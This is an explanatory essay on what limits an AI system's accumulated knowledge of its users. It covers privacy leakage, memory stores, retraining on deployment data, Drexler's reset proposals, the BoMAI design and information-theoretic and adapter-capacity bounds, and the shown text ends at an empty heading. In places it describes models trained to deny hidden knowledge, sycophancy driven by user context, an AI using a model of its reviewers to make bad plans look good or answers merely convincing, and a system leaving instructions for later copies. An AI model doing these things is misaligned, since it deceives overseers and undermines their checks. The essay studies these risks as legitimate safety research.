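# Stateless episodes, memory limits and retraining: what bounds an AI system's accumulated knowledge of its users

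## What an AI system can learn about its users, and where it is kept

An AI system that answers questions for the public also takes in information about the people who ask them. A request for help with a letter or a floor plan contains facts about its writer, most of which have no further use once the system has answered. Whether those facts are deleted or accumulate depends on what the service built around the model erases after an answer, what it stores, and what its operator later uses for training. Privacy researchers study this because they worry about profiles of individuals. Some AI safety researchers worry that a very capable system with a detailed picture of human beings would be harder to check and better able to manipulate the people in charge of it.

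Suppose a woman is adapting a house and sends an AI design tool 200 queries over a year. In one, she asks for a ramp to a front door 45 centimetres above the path, with a slope that a wheelchair user can manage alone. A reader of that query learns that she writes in English, uses metric units and has a wheelchair user in mind. The wheelchair user might be her, her father, a client or a future buyer.

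Most of this can be worked out from the full set of 200. She asks for a kitchen worktop at 75 centimetres and later for a step-free shower beside the main bedroom, so the wheelchair user probably lives there. A question about snow load narrows down the region, and one about a conservation rule narrows down the town. In April she asks for room for a cot, and from September the budgets she mentions are half what they were. She never gives a name, an age or an income, but a neighbour who read the list would know whose house it was.

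Researchers measure such *leakage*, meaning information about people that passes into the system, in bits where they can. A fact that halves the number of people who fit a description is worth one bit, and 33 halvings reduce the population of the world to a single person. Bits from different queries add up fully only if the facts are independent. For example, her second question, about wheelchair clearances, adds almost nothing to what the ramp had already revealed.

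An AI system can infer some facts about a user from a small part of their chat history, while others may take much more. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, spread almost evenly over time, with the first half of a history holding 52.2% of the flagged messages on average. They then removed the messages in which people explicitly described themselves and had an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, guess country, gender and age bracket from increasingly long portions of the rest. Where the model settled on the right answer, the median history required only the first 5% for country and gender, the smallest portion tested, but 70% for age. For someone with 200 queries, that is the first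 10 compared with the first 140. Many of the guesses were wrong, however. The model misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over, so a system can add to a user's profile without making it accurate.

Details that don't identify a person separately can also do so when combined. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two pseudonymous profiles each, one from a large film forum and one from smaller ones, and used language models to match the halves. At a threshold where 90% of the proposed matches were right, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Forum posts differ from chat logs because people write them for an audience, but one long conversation with an AI can also reveal enough to identify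 someone. The same group identified 9 of 33 scientists, by its own hand-checked count, from redacted transcripts of a single interview each with an AI interviewer.

### Where the information sits

An *episode* is one run of a model from a starting state to the end of a task or conversation. A *reset* returns the system to a fixed starting state before the next episode. *Carried state* is anything that survives an episode and can affect a later one. Whether information from the woman's 200 queries accumulates depends on carried state.

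Her design tool is built on a language model, whose *weights* are billions of numbers that are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. During an episode the model processes a *context*, which consists of her query, the earlier turns of the conversation and the operator's instructions, up to a fixed maximum length. It stores intermediate results (keys and values) in a *KV cache* so that it does not have to process the same text again for every new word. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) classes the context and KV cache together as working memory, separate from memory in the weights and memory in external stores.

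The weights persist across episodes, but when a conversation ends, the model loses access to the text in its context unless the service sends it again. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, says that KV caches usually last for a session and need not persist across separate interactions. By default, then, a bare language model carries nothing about the woman from one episode to the next, because the context is gone and her queries have not changed the weights.

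Developers change this with memory stores and fine-tuning. A *memory store* is a database of notes, summaries or past chats, and the service adds text from it to later contexts. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model's weights on new data. If that data includes a user's queries, the weights can retain traces of them.

Services also keep material that the model may never read again. By default, OpenAI's published policy for developers using its API is to keep abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and stored conversations until someone deletes them. OpenAI may also hold the model's encrypted keys and values for up to 24 hours in a *prompt cache*, which speeds up later requests with the same opening. It does not train on this data unless the customer opts in.

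### Four routes

An AI system can accumulate information about a user within a single episode, as each turn adds to what the model can infer from the context. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tracked this in a small pilot with two invented personas and eight rounds of simulated conversation. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started from three facts and ended with more than 120 inferred attributes. The models were instructed to retain earlier attributes, so some growth was built in. The differences between models are more informative. The five that accumulated attributes fastest dropped between 0.4% and 5% of them from one round to the next, while two small models dropped 70% to 82%.

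An AI system usually carries what it learns about a user from one session to the next in a memory store. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, had a language model play 300 users, each with 24 attributes from US census records, through 80 sessions with a support assistant. Every session began with a fresh context, but in half of the runs the assistant also received summaries of the earlier sessions. By the later sessions, the records of those runs revealed more of the users' attributes than the records of the other runs, and the gap generally widened over time. This was partly because the assistant, in the ordinary course of helping, brought up details from earlier sessions and the users confirmed them.

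Information can also pass from one user to another. Copilot Memory, a feature of Microsoft's code-hosting platform GitHub, keeps each programmer's preferences private but shares facts about a code repository with everyone who has access to both the repository and the feature. Microsoft warns in the documentation for its code editor, VS Code, against putting secrets or sensitive personal information in the shared facts: "Repository facts are shared, not private notes." ShareMem, the research system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), goes further by pooling AI agents' experience across users while keeping each user's preferences separate. How well such a design protects people depends on that separation, and some facts are both reusable lessons and information about a user. For example, a lesson about fitting a lift into a narrow house may help other users but also reveal that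 someone in such a house needed one.

The longest route by which an AI system can learn about its users runs from one model generation to the next. *Deployment data* consists of the queries, outputs and user reactions that an operator collects while a system is in use, and an *accepted output* is one that a user kept, chose or approved. In March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on interaction data from individual Copilot plans unless users opted out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). This data includes inputs, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and outputs that users accepted or modified. Business and enterprise plans are exempt. GitHub had already trained on interactions from Microsoft employees and reported that users then accepted more of the suggestions. Resetting a system between episodes does not block this route, because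 the next model starts from different weights.

### The model, the operator and the outsider

Within a single service, what the model can use, what its operator holds and what an outsider can extract can all differ. If the design tool resets after every query and its operator keeps logs for 30 days, the model can use only the current query, while the operator holds about 16 of the woman's queries at any time. An outsider who can only type questions into the tool gets none of these, but one who breaks into the log server gets them all without accessing the model.

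In the runs without memory in the experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, the assistant saw nothing from earlier sessions, but a summary of every session went into a record, and the researchers inferred attributes from that record too. Operators can have good reasons to keep such a record even when the model is stateless. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, whereas the company's existing safety checks for customers with zero retention examine each interaction alone.

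Research has covered these questions unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted privacy incidents by whose data is exposed, who sees it and what role the model plays. For example, the model acts as a data store when it repeats training text, but has no direct role when a provider leaks chat transcripts. They found that 92% of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats.

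Extraction experiments are the usual way to find out what a model holds. Recovering a phone number that appeared only in one user's chats shows that the model held it, but if nobody recovers the number, the model may still hold it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on answers that always suited a user of one gender and trained to deny having any such information. An auditor who asked only direct questions would have missed the information, because the model denied having it. But on test questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the model scored about as well as one with the gender written into its context.

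A successful test can also mislead if the information it finds could have come from somewhere else. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, or *probes*, on the internal activity of an open chatbot. The probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which the researchers took as evidence that the chatbot contained a "user model". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-analysed the data without a language model, using only counts of words and letter sequences from the conversations. That method scored 0.98 for age, the same as the probe, and 0.92 for gender, against the probe's 0.94. Because the wording alone predicted these two traits about as well, the probes' success leaves open whether the chatbot had a user model. A later study, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*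 (2026), found that in some later layers of newer open models, probes generally beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer, but neither comparison rules out that the probes were picking up the wording.

### Should a capable system know much about people?

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the safety case for keeping a powerful AI system ignorant of people. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They use *human model* to mean a learned model of what people approve of, or of how people think and behave. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle most intellectual tasks, and with how anyone could check its work.

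Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI system to design a city's transit network. Engineers first run it on data from made-up cities and find that the plans look sensible. If the system has no model of its reviewers, this is decent evidence that the plans are sensible. If it was trained on human approval, the plans may look sensible because the system has learned what reviewers like. By Bayes' rule, the evidence is weaker the more often bad plans look good, and a model of the reviewers can make that happen more often. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies from past exam papers, whose marks then reflect skill at exams more than knowledge of the subject. They concede that the problem can still arise without human models, because engineers who keep rejecting and repairing designs until one looks right also select for designs that fool them, but they expect this pressure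 to be weaker.

The accepted outputs that coding tools now collect are a record of approval in this sense. Some evidence also suggests that knowledge of a particular user can shift answers towards what that user will like. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of context from each of 38 users and measured how often the replies were too affirming. Stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more sycophantic even with invented context that came from no user, so knowledge of the user cannot fully explain the effect.

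Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is mistakes in building the system. A programming error, such as a reversed sign in the objective, could have worse results in a system that knows a great deal about human preferences than in one that knows only puzzles. A good model of human psychology also makes manipulation much easier. But they also list reasons why it may be impossible to keep a system ignorant of people. Information about what people want is most of what makes a system useful, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

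Oversight adds to the difficulty because it can give a system information about its reviewers. Grading results alone reveals little. If the task is to predict how a protein folds, for example, the grade can come from a laboratory measurement, which contains almost no information about the reviewer. But a system trained only on results may reach them by methods that nobody wanted, so a careful supervisor will want to judge its reasoning as well. Each such judgement carries information about what people notice, believe and let pass, so oversight meant to prevent manipulation also gives the system some of the information it would need to manipulate people. How much this matters depends on the task. In physics, feedback on reasoning could be the system's main source of information about humans, while a system that writes advertising needs a model of its audience anyway. Without this feedback,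 a system would have to find its own ways of reasoning, which people might understand less well.

The argument about human models concerns knowledge of people in general, but the woman with the design tool has reason to care about what the system keeps about her in particular. The two are separate in current language models, which learn a great deal about people from human writing before the first user arrives. Resetting a problem-solver after each task, as the engineer K. Eric Drexler has proposed, can stop her 200 queries from accumulating in the model, but it does not remove what the starting weights already contain about people like her.

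## Proposals to reset a problem-solver between tasks

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, combined the reset with limits on what a system starts with and on what people later teach it. He assumed that AI systems can build systems more capable than themselves, that nobody can read what those systems contain, that commercial pressure guarantees their use, and that nobody yet knows how to control them. In the meantime, he wanted a way to use very capable problem-solvers without creating a system with broad knowledge of the world and its own long-range plans for it. His concern was danger rather than privacy, but both depend on what information a system has and how long it keeps it.

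### What a system starts with, is taught and keeps

*Distillation* uses one AI system to rewrite another. Drexler asks for the smallest system that can still learn well, with size measured by minimum description length (MDL), whereas engineers would normally ask for a smarter one. The small system passes if it performs well on a broad range of tasks after studying suitable course material, so it shouldn't store any fact that a course can supply. Vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach, so a distilled learner would contain none and could not guess which language its teachers used. Most of biology would also be left out, while mathematics and logic would probably stay.

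Drexler expects plans for acting in the outside world to disappear as well, because a specific plan has to contain specific facts. A hostile system might hide a plan inside machinery that the learner needs. He answers that the system doing the rewriting could build new, compact machinery with the same function and discard the old without understanding it. This works only if the rewriting system is not hostile itself. He assumes that the ability to improve AI systems arrives before dangerous agency does, or that developers can ensure this order by returning to an early, harmless version.

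People then teach copies of the small learner, and *knowledge metering* means controlling what they teach. One copy might study theorem proving and another the design of hypersonic aircraft. An auditor who cannot read a specialist's internals can still read its course material, which limits what it could have learned. But a system can also infer things it was not taught, and Drexler concedes that for informal knowledge about the world, it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much it could work out from what it has been given. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) was more confident that such inference has limits, pointing out that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics taught without language.

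House design is a less favourable case than physics, because houses are built to fit human bodies. A specialist that has studied only structures and materials would learn very little about occupants from a single specification with a handrail at 90 centimetres. From ten thousand specifications, though, it could estimate how tall occupants usually are, how far they can reach and how many cannot use stairs.

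Drexler's third measure, *checkpoint/restart*, deals with this build-up. He accepts that tasks in some fields carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, but argues that it "need not be cumulative", because a problem-solver can work without keeping anything from earlier runs. Developers save a copy of the specialist once its teaching is finished and start every task from that copy, so even the ten-thousandth specification goes to a system that has seen no others. Engineers also have ordinary reasons to work this way, since a fixed starting state makes behaviour consistent and faults easier to trace.

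Drexler supports the claim with an argument about how software works and reports no experiment. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a saved copy cannot contain information that arrived later. But "need not" describes what developers could do, not what they will do.

Current language models usually have this third property without the other two, since training on human writing is nearly the opposite of metering. By 2019 Drexler accepted some of this. He argued that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still do a narrow task such as translation, and he recommended building models that predict human approval, because they could help people oversee other systems. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about human models applies directly to such models, and restarting them after every task would not help, because the saved copy they restart from contains the knowledge.

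### One design in the catalogue

A problem-solver that forgets everything has to solve the same problem again for every customer. Drexler therefore describes a more relaxed policy that lets a system keep its finished results, such as theorems, circuits and mechanical designs, in a compact standard form.

His appendix sketches an engineering system in which a "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses requirements with the user and holds the user's language and preference settings. Another component turns the bot's diagrams and tables into a formal description of the task in essentially physical terms. Design generators propose solutions, and evaluators score them using simulations. The evaluators occasionally send a design to a *curator*, which adds it to a catalogue if it is new enough and performs well enough. The generators can later look up the design instead of working it out again.

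Suppose the woman from the earlier example asks this system for her ramp and adds that the front garden is 6.5 metres deep. The generators receive a rise of 450 millimetres, a maximum slope of 1 in 15, the depth of the garden and the local snow load. At that slope the ramp must be 6.75 metres long, too long for the garden, so the generators fold it in two and design a landing that sheds snow at the turn. The landing is new, and the curator accepts the design.

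If the catalogue keeps the ramp exactly as built, it also keeps her measurements. If there are 100 plausible door heights, 90 plausible garden depths and eight snow zones, all equally common and independent, her combination fits one house in 72,000, which gives about 16 bits of identifying information. In a country with ten million houses, around 140 would match.

Drexler recommends storing designs in canonical, parameterised form instead. *Parameterised* means that the entry has blanks in place of her numbers, so it describes when to fold the ramp and how to shape the landing for any rise, slope and depth. *Canonical* means that each design has one standard written form, so the entry keeps no trace of her phrasing or the order of her requests. He recommends this for engineering reasons, because such entries contain less information, apply more widely and are easier to search. Privacy is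 a substantial side benefit, since the entry omits the door height, the garden and the language she wrote in.

Some information about her could still survive. The entry shows that somebody in a snowy place needed a ramp they could use alone. If the curator records the range of sizes the evaluators tested, that range may centre on hers. If it records dates, anyone reading the catalogue could connect the ramp with a low kitchen worktop that arrived the same afternoon.

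The test for novelty also tends to select designs that could identify a customer. A standard ramp adds nothing to the catalogue, so the curator ignores it. A bathroom for someone who is 2.1 metres tall and has the use of one arm is far more likely to be added, and far more likely to identify the person who asked for it. An operator could remove the dates and hold each design back until several unconnected customers had needed something similar. That would protect people with unusual needs, but the catalogue would lose the designs that are hardest to reinvent. Drexler leaves these choices open.

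The chat bot also needs a store of user settings. He notes that any or all of the specialists could begin each task in a fixed state, but a bot that restarts this way will greet the woman in the right language only if it receives her settings again. In his design the bot does none of the engineering, so her settings don't reach the most capable components. This separation protects her, but it would fail if someone later connected the parts.

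Drexler also warns that people could combine safe components into a system with risky capabilities, so his techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves. He adds that even a system that followed his template could be dangerous, because there is no sharp line between the reasoning used to design a circuit and the reasoning used to plan a strategy. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the report, likewise described the range of safe applications as an open question. Information about people can also build up when records are combined. The settings file, the catalogue and the simulator's job log may each reveal little, but someone who matches their entries by time learns which account asked for a folded ramp in a particular snow zone.

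### A short-sighted system with a long memory

Some proposals divide an AI system's work into episodes without erasing anything between them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes one such theoretical design, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI). The design is meant to remove the incentive that a system maximising long-run reward has to seize control of whatever supplies the reward, and of the people who might interfere.

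BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types messages to it and gives rewards between 0 and 1. It chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's total reward. If the operator opens the door early, the episode ends and the remaining rewards are zero. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards are settled, so power outside the room would not increase them.

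BoMAI's learning, however, continues across episodes. It considers a very large set of *world-models*, programs that predict what the operator will type and how much reward will follow. It uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that have predicted well, counting every step of every episode so far. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable world-model and plans with it. If the woman were the operator and each of her 200 queries were an episode, BoMAI would plan for the last one using a model fitted to the previous 199, including which answers she had rewarded.

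BoMAI also learns about a second person, a human mentor who chooses the actions in some episodes. From these episodes, BoMAI updates a separate set of hypotheses about how the mentor decides. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it about the world and the mentor, capped at 1. BoMAI therefore calls on the mentor less often as there is less left to learn.

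The world-models have a memory that spans episodes. Each has a small workspace for predictions during an episode and an unlimited one for use between episodes, when it can work out how the outside world has changed. Cohen and colleagues penalise models that need a large workspace during an episode. This favours models that treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, and in such models interfering with it brings no benefit. The penalty does not discourage models from keeping a detailed picture of the outside world, or of the operator's life, and updating it between episodes.

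Resetting BoMAI after each episode would remove most of its value. It would start every episode with its original beliefs, plan with the same untrained model and call on the mentor at the same rate forever. The proof that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor depends on an ever-growing history, and so does the proof that it will probably settle on world-models that give it no reason to interfere with the outside world. BoMAI's memory is therefore necessary for the argument that it is safe, as well as for its competence.

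BoMAI needs far too much computation to build, and its safety proof covers only its eventual behaviour. The proof also assumes that any sufficiently accurate world-model in which outside interference increases reward needs more memory than the true one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, offered preliminary evidence from ten simulated control tasks, where successful neural networks tended to be wider in larger environments. These tasks did not test the assumption directly, and they did not claim to have settled it. The same paper describes a variant that tries to make people better at forecasting. Its memory is even more explicit, because it can read a running log of which events from earlier episodes came true.

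What BoMAI has learned about its operator matters even if it never looks beyond the current episode. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can detect errors. A model of the operator fitted to 199 earlier reactions would help BoMAI be convincing. The researchers consider this kind of deception tolerable because people could discover a bad answer later and try again with a better-informed team. The short-sighted goal limits what BoMAI has reason to do with its knowledge of the operator, but that knowledge keeps growing. Conversely, a system that forgets everything could still have a far-sighted goal, and might pursue it by leaving instructions for later copies in the documents it writes.

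### What a reset has to assume

The argument that resets stop information from building up needs four assumptions:

1. Every episode begins from the same fixed state.
2. No other store carries information between episodes.
3. Episodes are short.
4. Nobody later trains the system on its tasks.

The starting state can depend on users even if no version of the system has trained on their data. Suppose an operator has eight versions and restores whichever one customers liked best last month. That choice carries up to three bits of information about the customers into the next month. This is much less than training could transfer, but the starting state is no longer fixed.

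Other stores include memory databases, caches, catalogues and any log that a later episode can read. The user also carries information between episodes. The woman may paste last month's floor plan into a new query, and BoMAI's operator returns to the room with their memories of earlier episodes. A reset cannot prevent this, although the person at least chooses what to bring.

Episodes need to be short for a reset to limit what the system can piece together about a user, because nothing is erased until the episode ends. If the design tool treats the whole house conversion as one task, all 200 queries fall within a single episode, and the system can connect the cot, the shower and the shrinking budget before the reset. Drexler describes an engineering system that goes back and forth with the user and repeats design cycles as often as necessary, and he states no limit on the length of a task.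 Cohen and colleagues do set a time limit, but only to make sure that each episode ends.

The assumption about later training is the one most at odds with commercial practice and with Drexler's own forecast. In 2019 Drexler predicted that central learning from pooled experience would probably dominate the development of advanced AI agents. His example was self-driving cars, which do not learn individually. The manufacturer trains centrally on experience from the whole fleet and sends out an improved version. A thousand copies gather as much experience in one day as a single copy would in almost three years. Even if each copy reset perfectly after every trip, the next version would still contain what the fleet had learned.

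Drexler's more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, combines frozen models with collective learning that can be audited and filtered. GitHub already follows this pattern when it trains on accepted Copilot suggestions. The protection for people whose queries go into such training depends on what the filter removes.

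## How much a reset or a memory limit can guarantee

Information theory turns Drexler's argument for restarting every task from a saved copy into a short proof. It also sets upper limits on what a system without resets can carry forward, but these limits are very loose for systems as large as a language model.

*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. If the woman with the design tool is equally likely to live in any of eight towns, the entropy of her town is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Suppose her question about snow load leaves two equally likely towns. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the question supplied 2 bits. *Mutual information*, written I, is this reduction averaged over everything she might have asked:

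I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Here H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. Mutual information is symmetric, so A reveals as much about B as B does about A. It is never negative, and it is zero when A and B are independent.

### The proof for resets

Let U stand for the facts about users, S for the carried state when an episode begins, and Xₜ for the query at step t, including any text that comes with it. Treat each query as its own episode, so that the solver has only S and Xₜ to work from. Reading S lowers the uncertainty about U from H(U) to H(U | S), and reading Xₜ then lowers it to H(U | S, Xₜ). Adding the two reductions gives the most that the solver could know about the users at that step:

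I(U; S, Xₜ) = I(U; S) + I(U; Xₜ | S)

The first term is the information the system had when the episode began, and the second is the information the query adds. Further calculation cannot raise the total, because processing data does not add information about the people it came from.

A reset returns S to a fixed value. A value that never varies cannot depend on users, so the first term is zero, and the condition in the second term makes no difference:

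I(U; S, Xₜ) = I(U; Xₜ)

Earlier queries have dropped out. The woman's 200th query reveals exactly what it would have revealed if she had sent it first.

The result also holds for a random starting state, as long as it is independent of U and Xₜ jointly. Independence from each separately is not enough. Suppose that one country limits ramps to a slope of 1 in 12 and another to 1 in 15, and that S is a list of which country has which rule, with nothing about the woman. A request for a 1 in 15 ramp reveals nothing about her country to a solver with no information about which country has that rule, but a solver that also has the list can work out where she lives. If the two countries were equally likely, and so were the two ways of assigning the rules, the list and the request would each give 0 bits about her country on their own and 1 bit together.

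### Weights that already contain knowledge of people

The weights of a language model contain many such lists. If S₀ is the weights as the developer ships them, the solver's total information about U after a reset is I(U; S₀) + I(U; Xₜ | S₀).

The first term is large if U includes general facts about how people live, and close to zero if U consists of one woman's private circumstances, which appeared in no training text. The second term can be larger than I(U; Xₜ), as in the ramp example, because a model that knows building rules, dialects and prices can infer more from the same sentence. Neither term contains her earlier queries, so a reset still stops the total from growing, but it doesn't make the total small.

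A solver may also fall well short of the total. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shannon's information theory, the source of these formulas, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. By Shannon's measure, the game-playing system AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because it trained without human data and everything it worked out already followed from the rules and a short learning algorithm. The paper proposes a different measure for observers with limited computing power. For privacy, Shannon's measure still gives a valid upper limit on what a model can infer, but two models with the same limit can infer very different amounts. A log from which a weak model can infer little today may reveal much more to a stronger model in three years.

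### Two limits without a reset

When a system does carry state forward, the size of the state limits what it can contain. A state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible values, so its entropy is at most b, and its mutual information with anything else cannot exceed its own entropy:

I(U; S) ≤ H(S) ≤ b

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) prove in *How much do language models memorize?* that if the training samples are independent, the information a model has memorised about each one adds up to no more than the entropy of the trained model.

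The other limit comes from what each step writes. Let Wₜ be whatever step t adds to the state. The state after t steps depends only on the starting state and the writes, so it cannot contain more about U than all of those together. Splitting that combined information into stages, as before, gives one term for the starting state and one for each write. No write can contribute more than its own entropy, so:

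I(U; Sₜ) ≤ I(U; S₀) + H(W₁) + H(W₂) + … + H(Wₜ)

An operator who tries to tighten this bound by adding up what each write reveals on its own can get too low a figure. Suppose one note records that account 4417 belongs to a particular nurse, and another that account 4417 asked for a ramp. Only the two together reveal that the nurse needed a ramp. The correct figure for each write is how much it adds to what the memory already reveals.

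Carried knowledge also cannot exceed H(U), the total uncertainty there is to remove. Suppose U consists of 40 unrelated yes-or-no facts about the woman, each as likely to be true as false, and every query reveals two of them at random. With resets, the solver has 2 bits at every step. If the system keeps everything, it has about 16 bits after 10 queries, 37 after 50 and practically all 40 after 200. Growth slows because later queries mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed, so by the time it stops, there is almost nothing left to protect. In practice H(U) also rises, because her circumstances change and every new customer brings another set of facts.

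### Eleven choices

Suppose the design tool shows the woman eight candidate designs and saves only the number of the one she picks, which is at most 3 bits. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, so giving each person a different number takes log₂(8.2 billion), or about 32.9 bits. Eleven choices of 3 bits each make 33 bits, or about 8.6 billion combinations, which is enough for everyone alive to have a different one.

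For this to work, every choice would have to divide the remaining candidates into eight equal groups, and each person's choices would have to be completely predictable. Real choices meet neither condition. If 65% of customers pick the first design and 5% pick each of the others, the entropy of a choice falls from 3 bits to 1.9. Some of that entropy is chance, since the same customer might choose differently on another day. If 1.5 bits of uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew everything about her, each choice reveals only 0.4 bits about her, and collecting 33 bits would take about 80 choices.

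Choices also overlap in what they reveal, as the woman's questions about the ramp and about wheelchair clearances did. In an example from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, learning that someone is a Capricorn gives you 3.58 bits of information if you know nothing else about them, 1.63 if you already know they were born in December, and none if you know their birthday.

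A choice among eight designs can reveal at most 3 bits about a user, but a sentence in a query can reveal far more if it states a rare fact. EFF calculated from 2007 figures that knowing someone lived in the Beverly Hills postal area provided 18.2 bits of identifying information, and knowing they lived in a Louisville postal area with 452 residents provided 23.8.

ITIF's *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), an article from a technology-policy think tank, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that almost any information is personal. Recognising someone as the same person as before is different from knowing who they are. To name the person in a record, an investigator needs a second source that links the same facts to names, so a favourite colour is useless without a database of favourite colours. ITIF is right that 33 bits do not include a name, but a design tool that recognised the woman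 every time could build a profile of her without learning her name.

The second source has also become easier to find. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets: a decade later* lists successful re-identification from browsing histories, credit card records, writing style and source code, and concludes that data with many observations per person is inherently vulnerable. Lermen and colleagues had a language-model agent with full internet access re-identify users of the technology forum Hacker News, which they estimate would take a human investigator hours.

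### How much fits in a small adapter

Instead of resetting a system, an operator could cap its memory. A cap below 33 bits would be too small to hold a unique identifier for even one person. But the parts of a language model that operators update are millions of times larger than that.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model, freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of new ones, called an *adapter*. Researchers estimate how much such weights can hold by training them on random data. Morris and colleagues trained language models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens (the units of text a model processes). Each sequence contained 704 bits, with no pattern to learn. A model that predicts a sequence well can compress it, so the number of bits a trained model saved below 704 measured how much of the sequence it had memorised.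 As they added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the method to adapters and measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a small model, compared with 3.95 when they fine-tuned all of its weights. An ordinary adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it can hold 80 million bits, enough for 2.4 million 33-bit identifiers.

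Other estimates vary with the task:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work as a range of 2 to 4 bits.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) arrives at only 0.78, for models that had to memorise random labels.
- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured 2.04 to 2.19 for larger sets of made-up facts, counting every parameter.

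Even at 0.78 bits, the same adapter would have room for about 950,000 identifiers.

None of these figures is a safe upper limit, because each records what a particular training method achieved. Capacity was still rising when Tan and colleagues stopped training. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little. They found that the network, excluding its table of word representations, needed fewer parameters per fact as the number of facts grew. An operator who wants a guaranteed limit has to use the file size, which is 640 million bits for the 40-million-parameter adapter at 16 bits per parameter.

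A much smaller adapter can still be useful. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 parameters raised a Qwen2.5 model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is enough for six identifiers. At the capacities measured in larger models, they would hold between 10 and 50 bits, though nobody has measured capacity at that scale. A cap tight enough to rule out identifying anyone would therefore also rule out one of the smallest useful updates on record. Ordinary fine-tuning needs a cap so loose that it would allow a file on millions of people.

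Training may store far less information than a model has room for. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter had room for more than 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems.

### What training on an accepted design writes

The 3-bit limit on a choice among eight designs assumes that the system saves only the design's number. Training on accepted outputs can store much more than that.

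In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a target text, so every token of an accepted design can leave a trace. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that reinforcement learning provides only a roughly constant number of bits per attempt, however long the attempt is. The company trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied about 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in the smallest standard adapter for the model. By the same reasoning, 200 choices among eight designs would supply at most three bits each, or 600 bits in total.

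That argument counts only the information in the rewards. The weight updates also depend on the query and the attempted answer, both of which can contain facts about the user. To test how much this matters, Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning, to about the same accuracy on three-digit addition. Reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits specific to its training problems, and supervised fine-tuning stored 193. Reinforcement learning stored some because the model already answered most problems correctly, and each rewarded attempt contained the full answer.

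One experiment tested whether training could store planted secrets, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model seldom produced the right code by chance and so there was almost nothing to reward.

This is reassuring for secrets that a model would never produce by itself, but the woman's query includes the depth of her garden. The design tool will use that depth in every candidate it draws, so any design she accepts will contain it. The planted codes never appeared in the questions, so the experiment does not show how much of a detail included in a query would survive.

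### Where the guarantee stops

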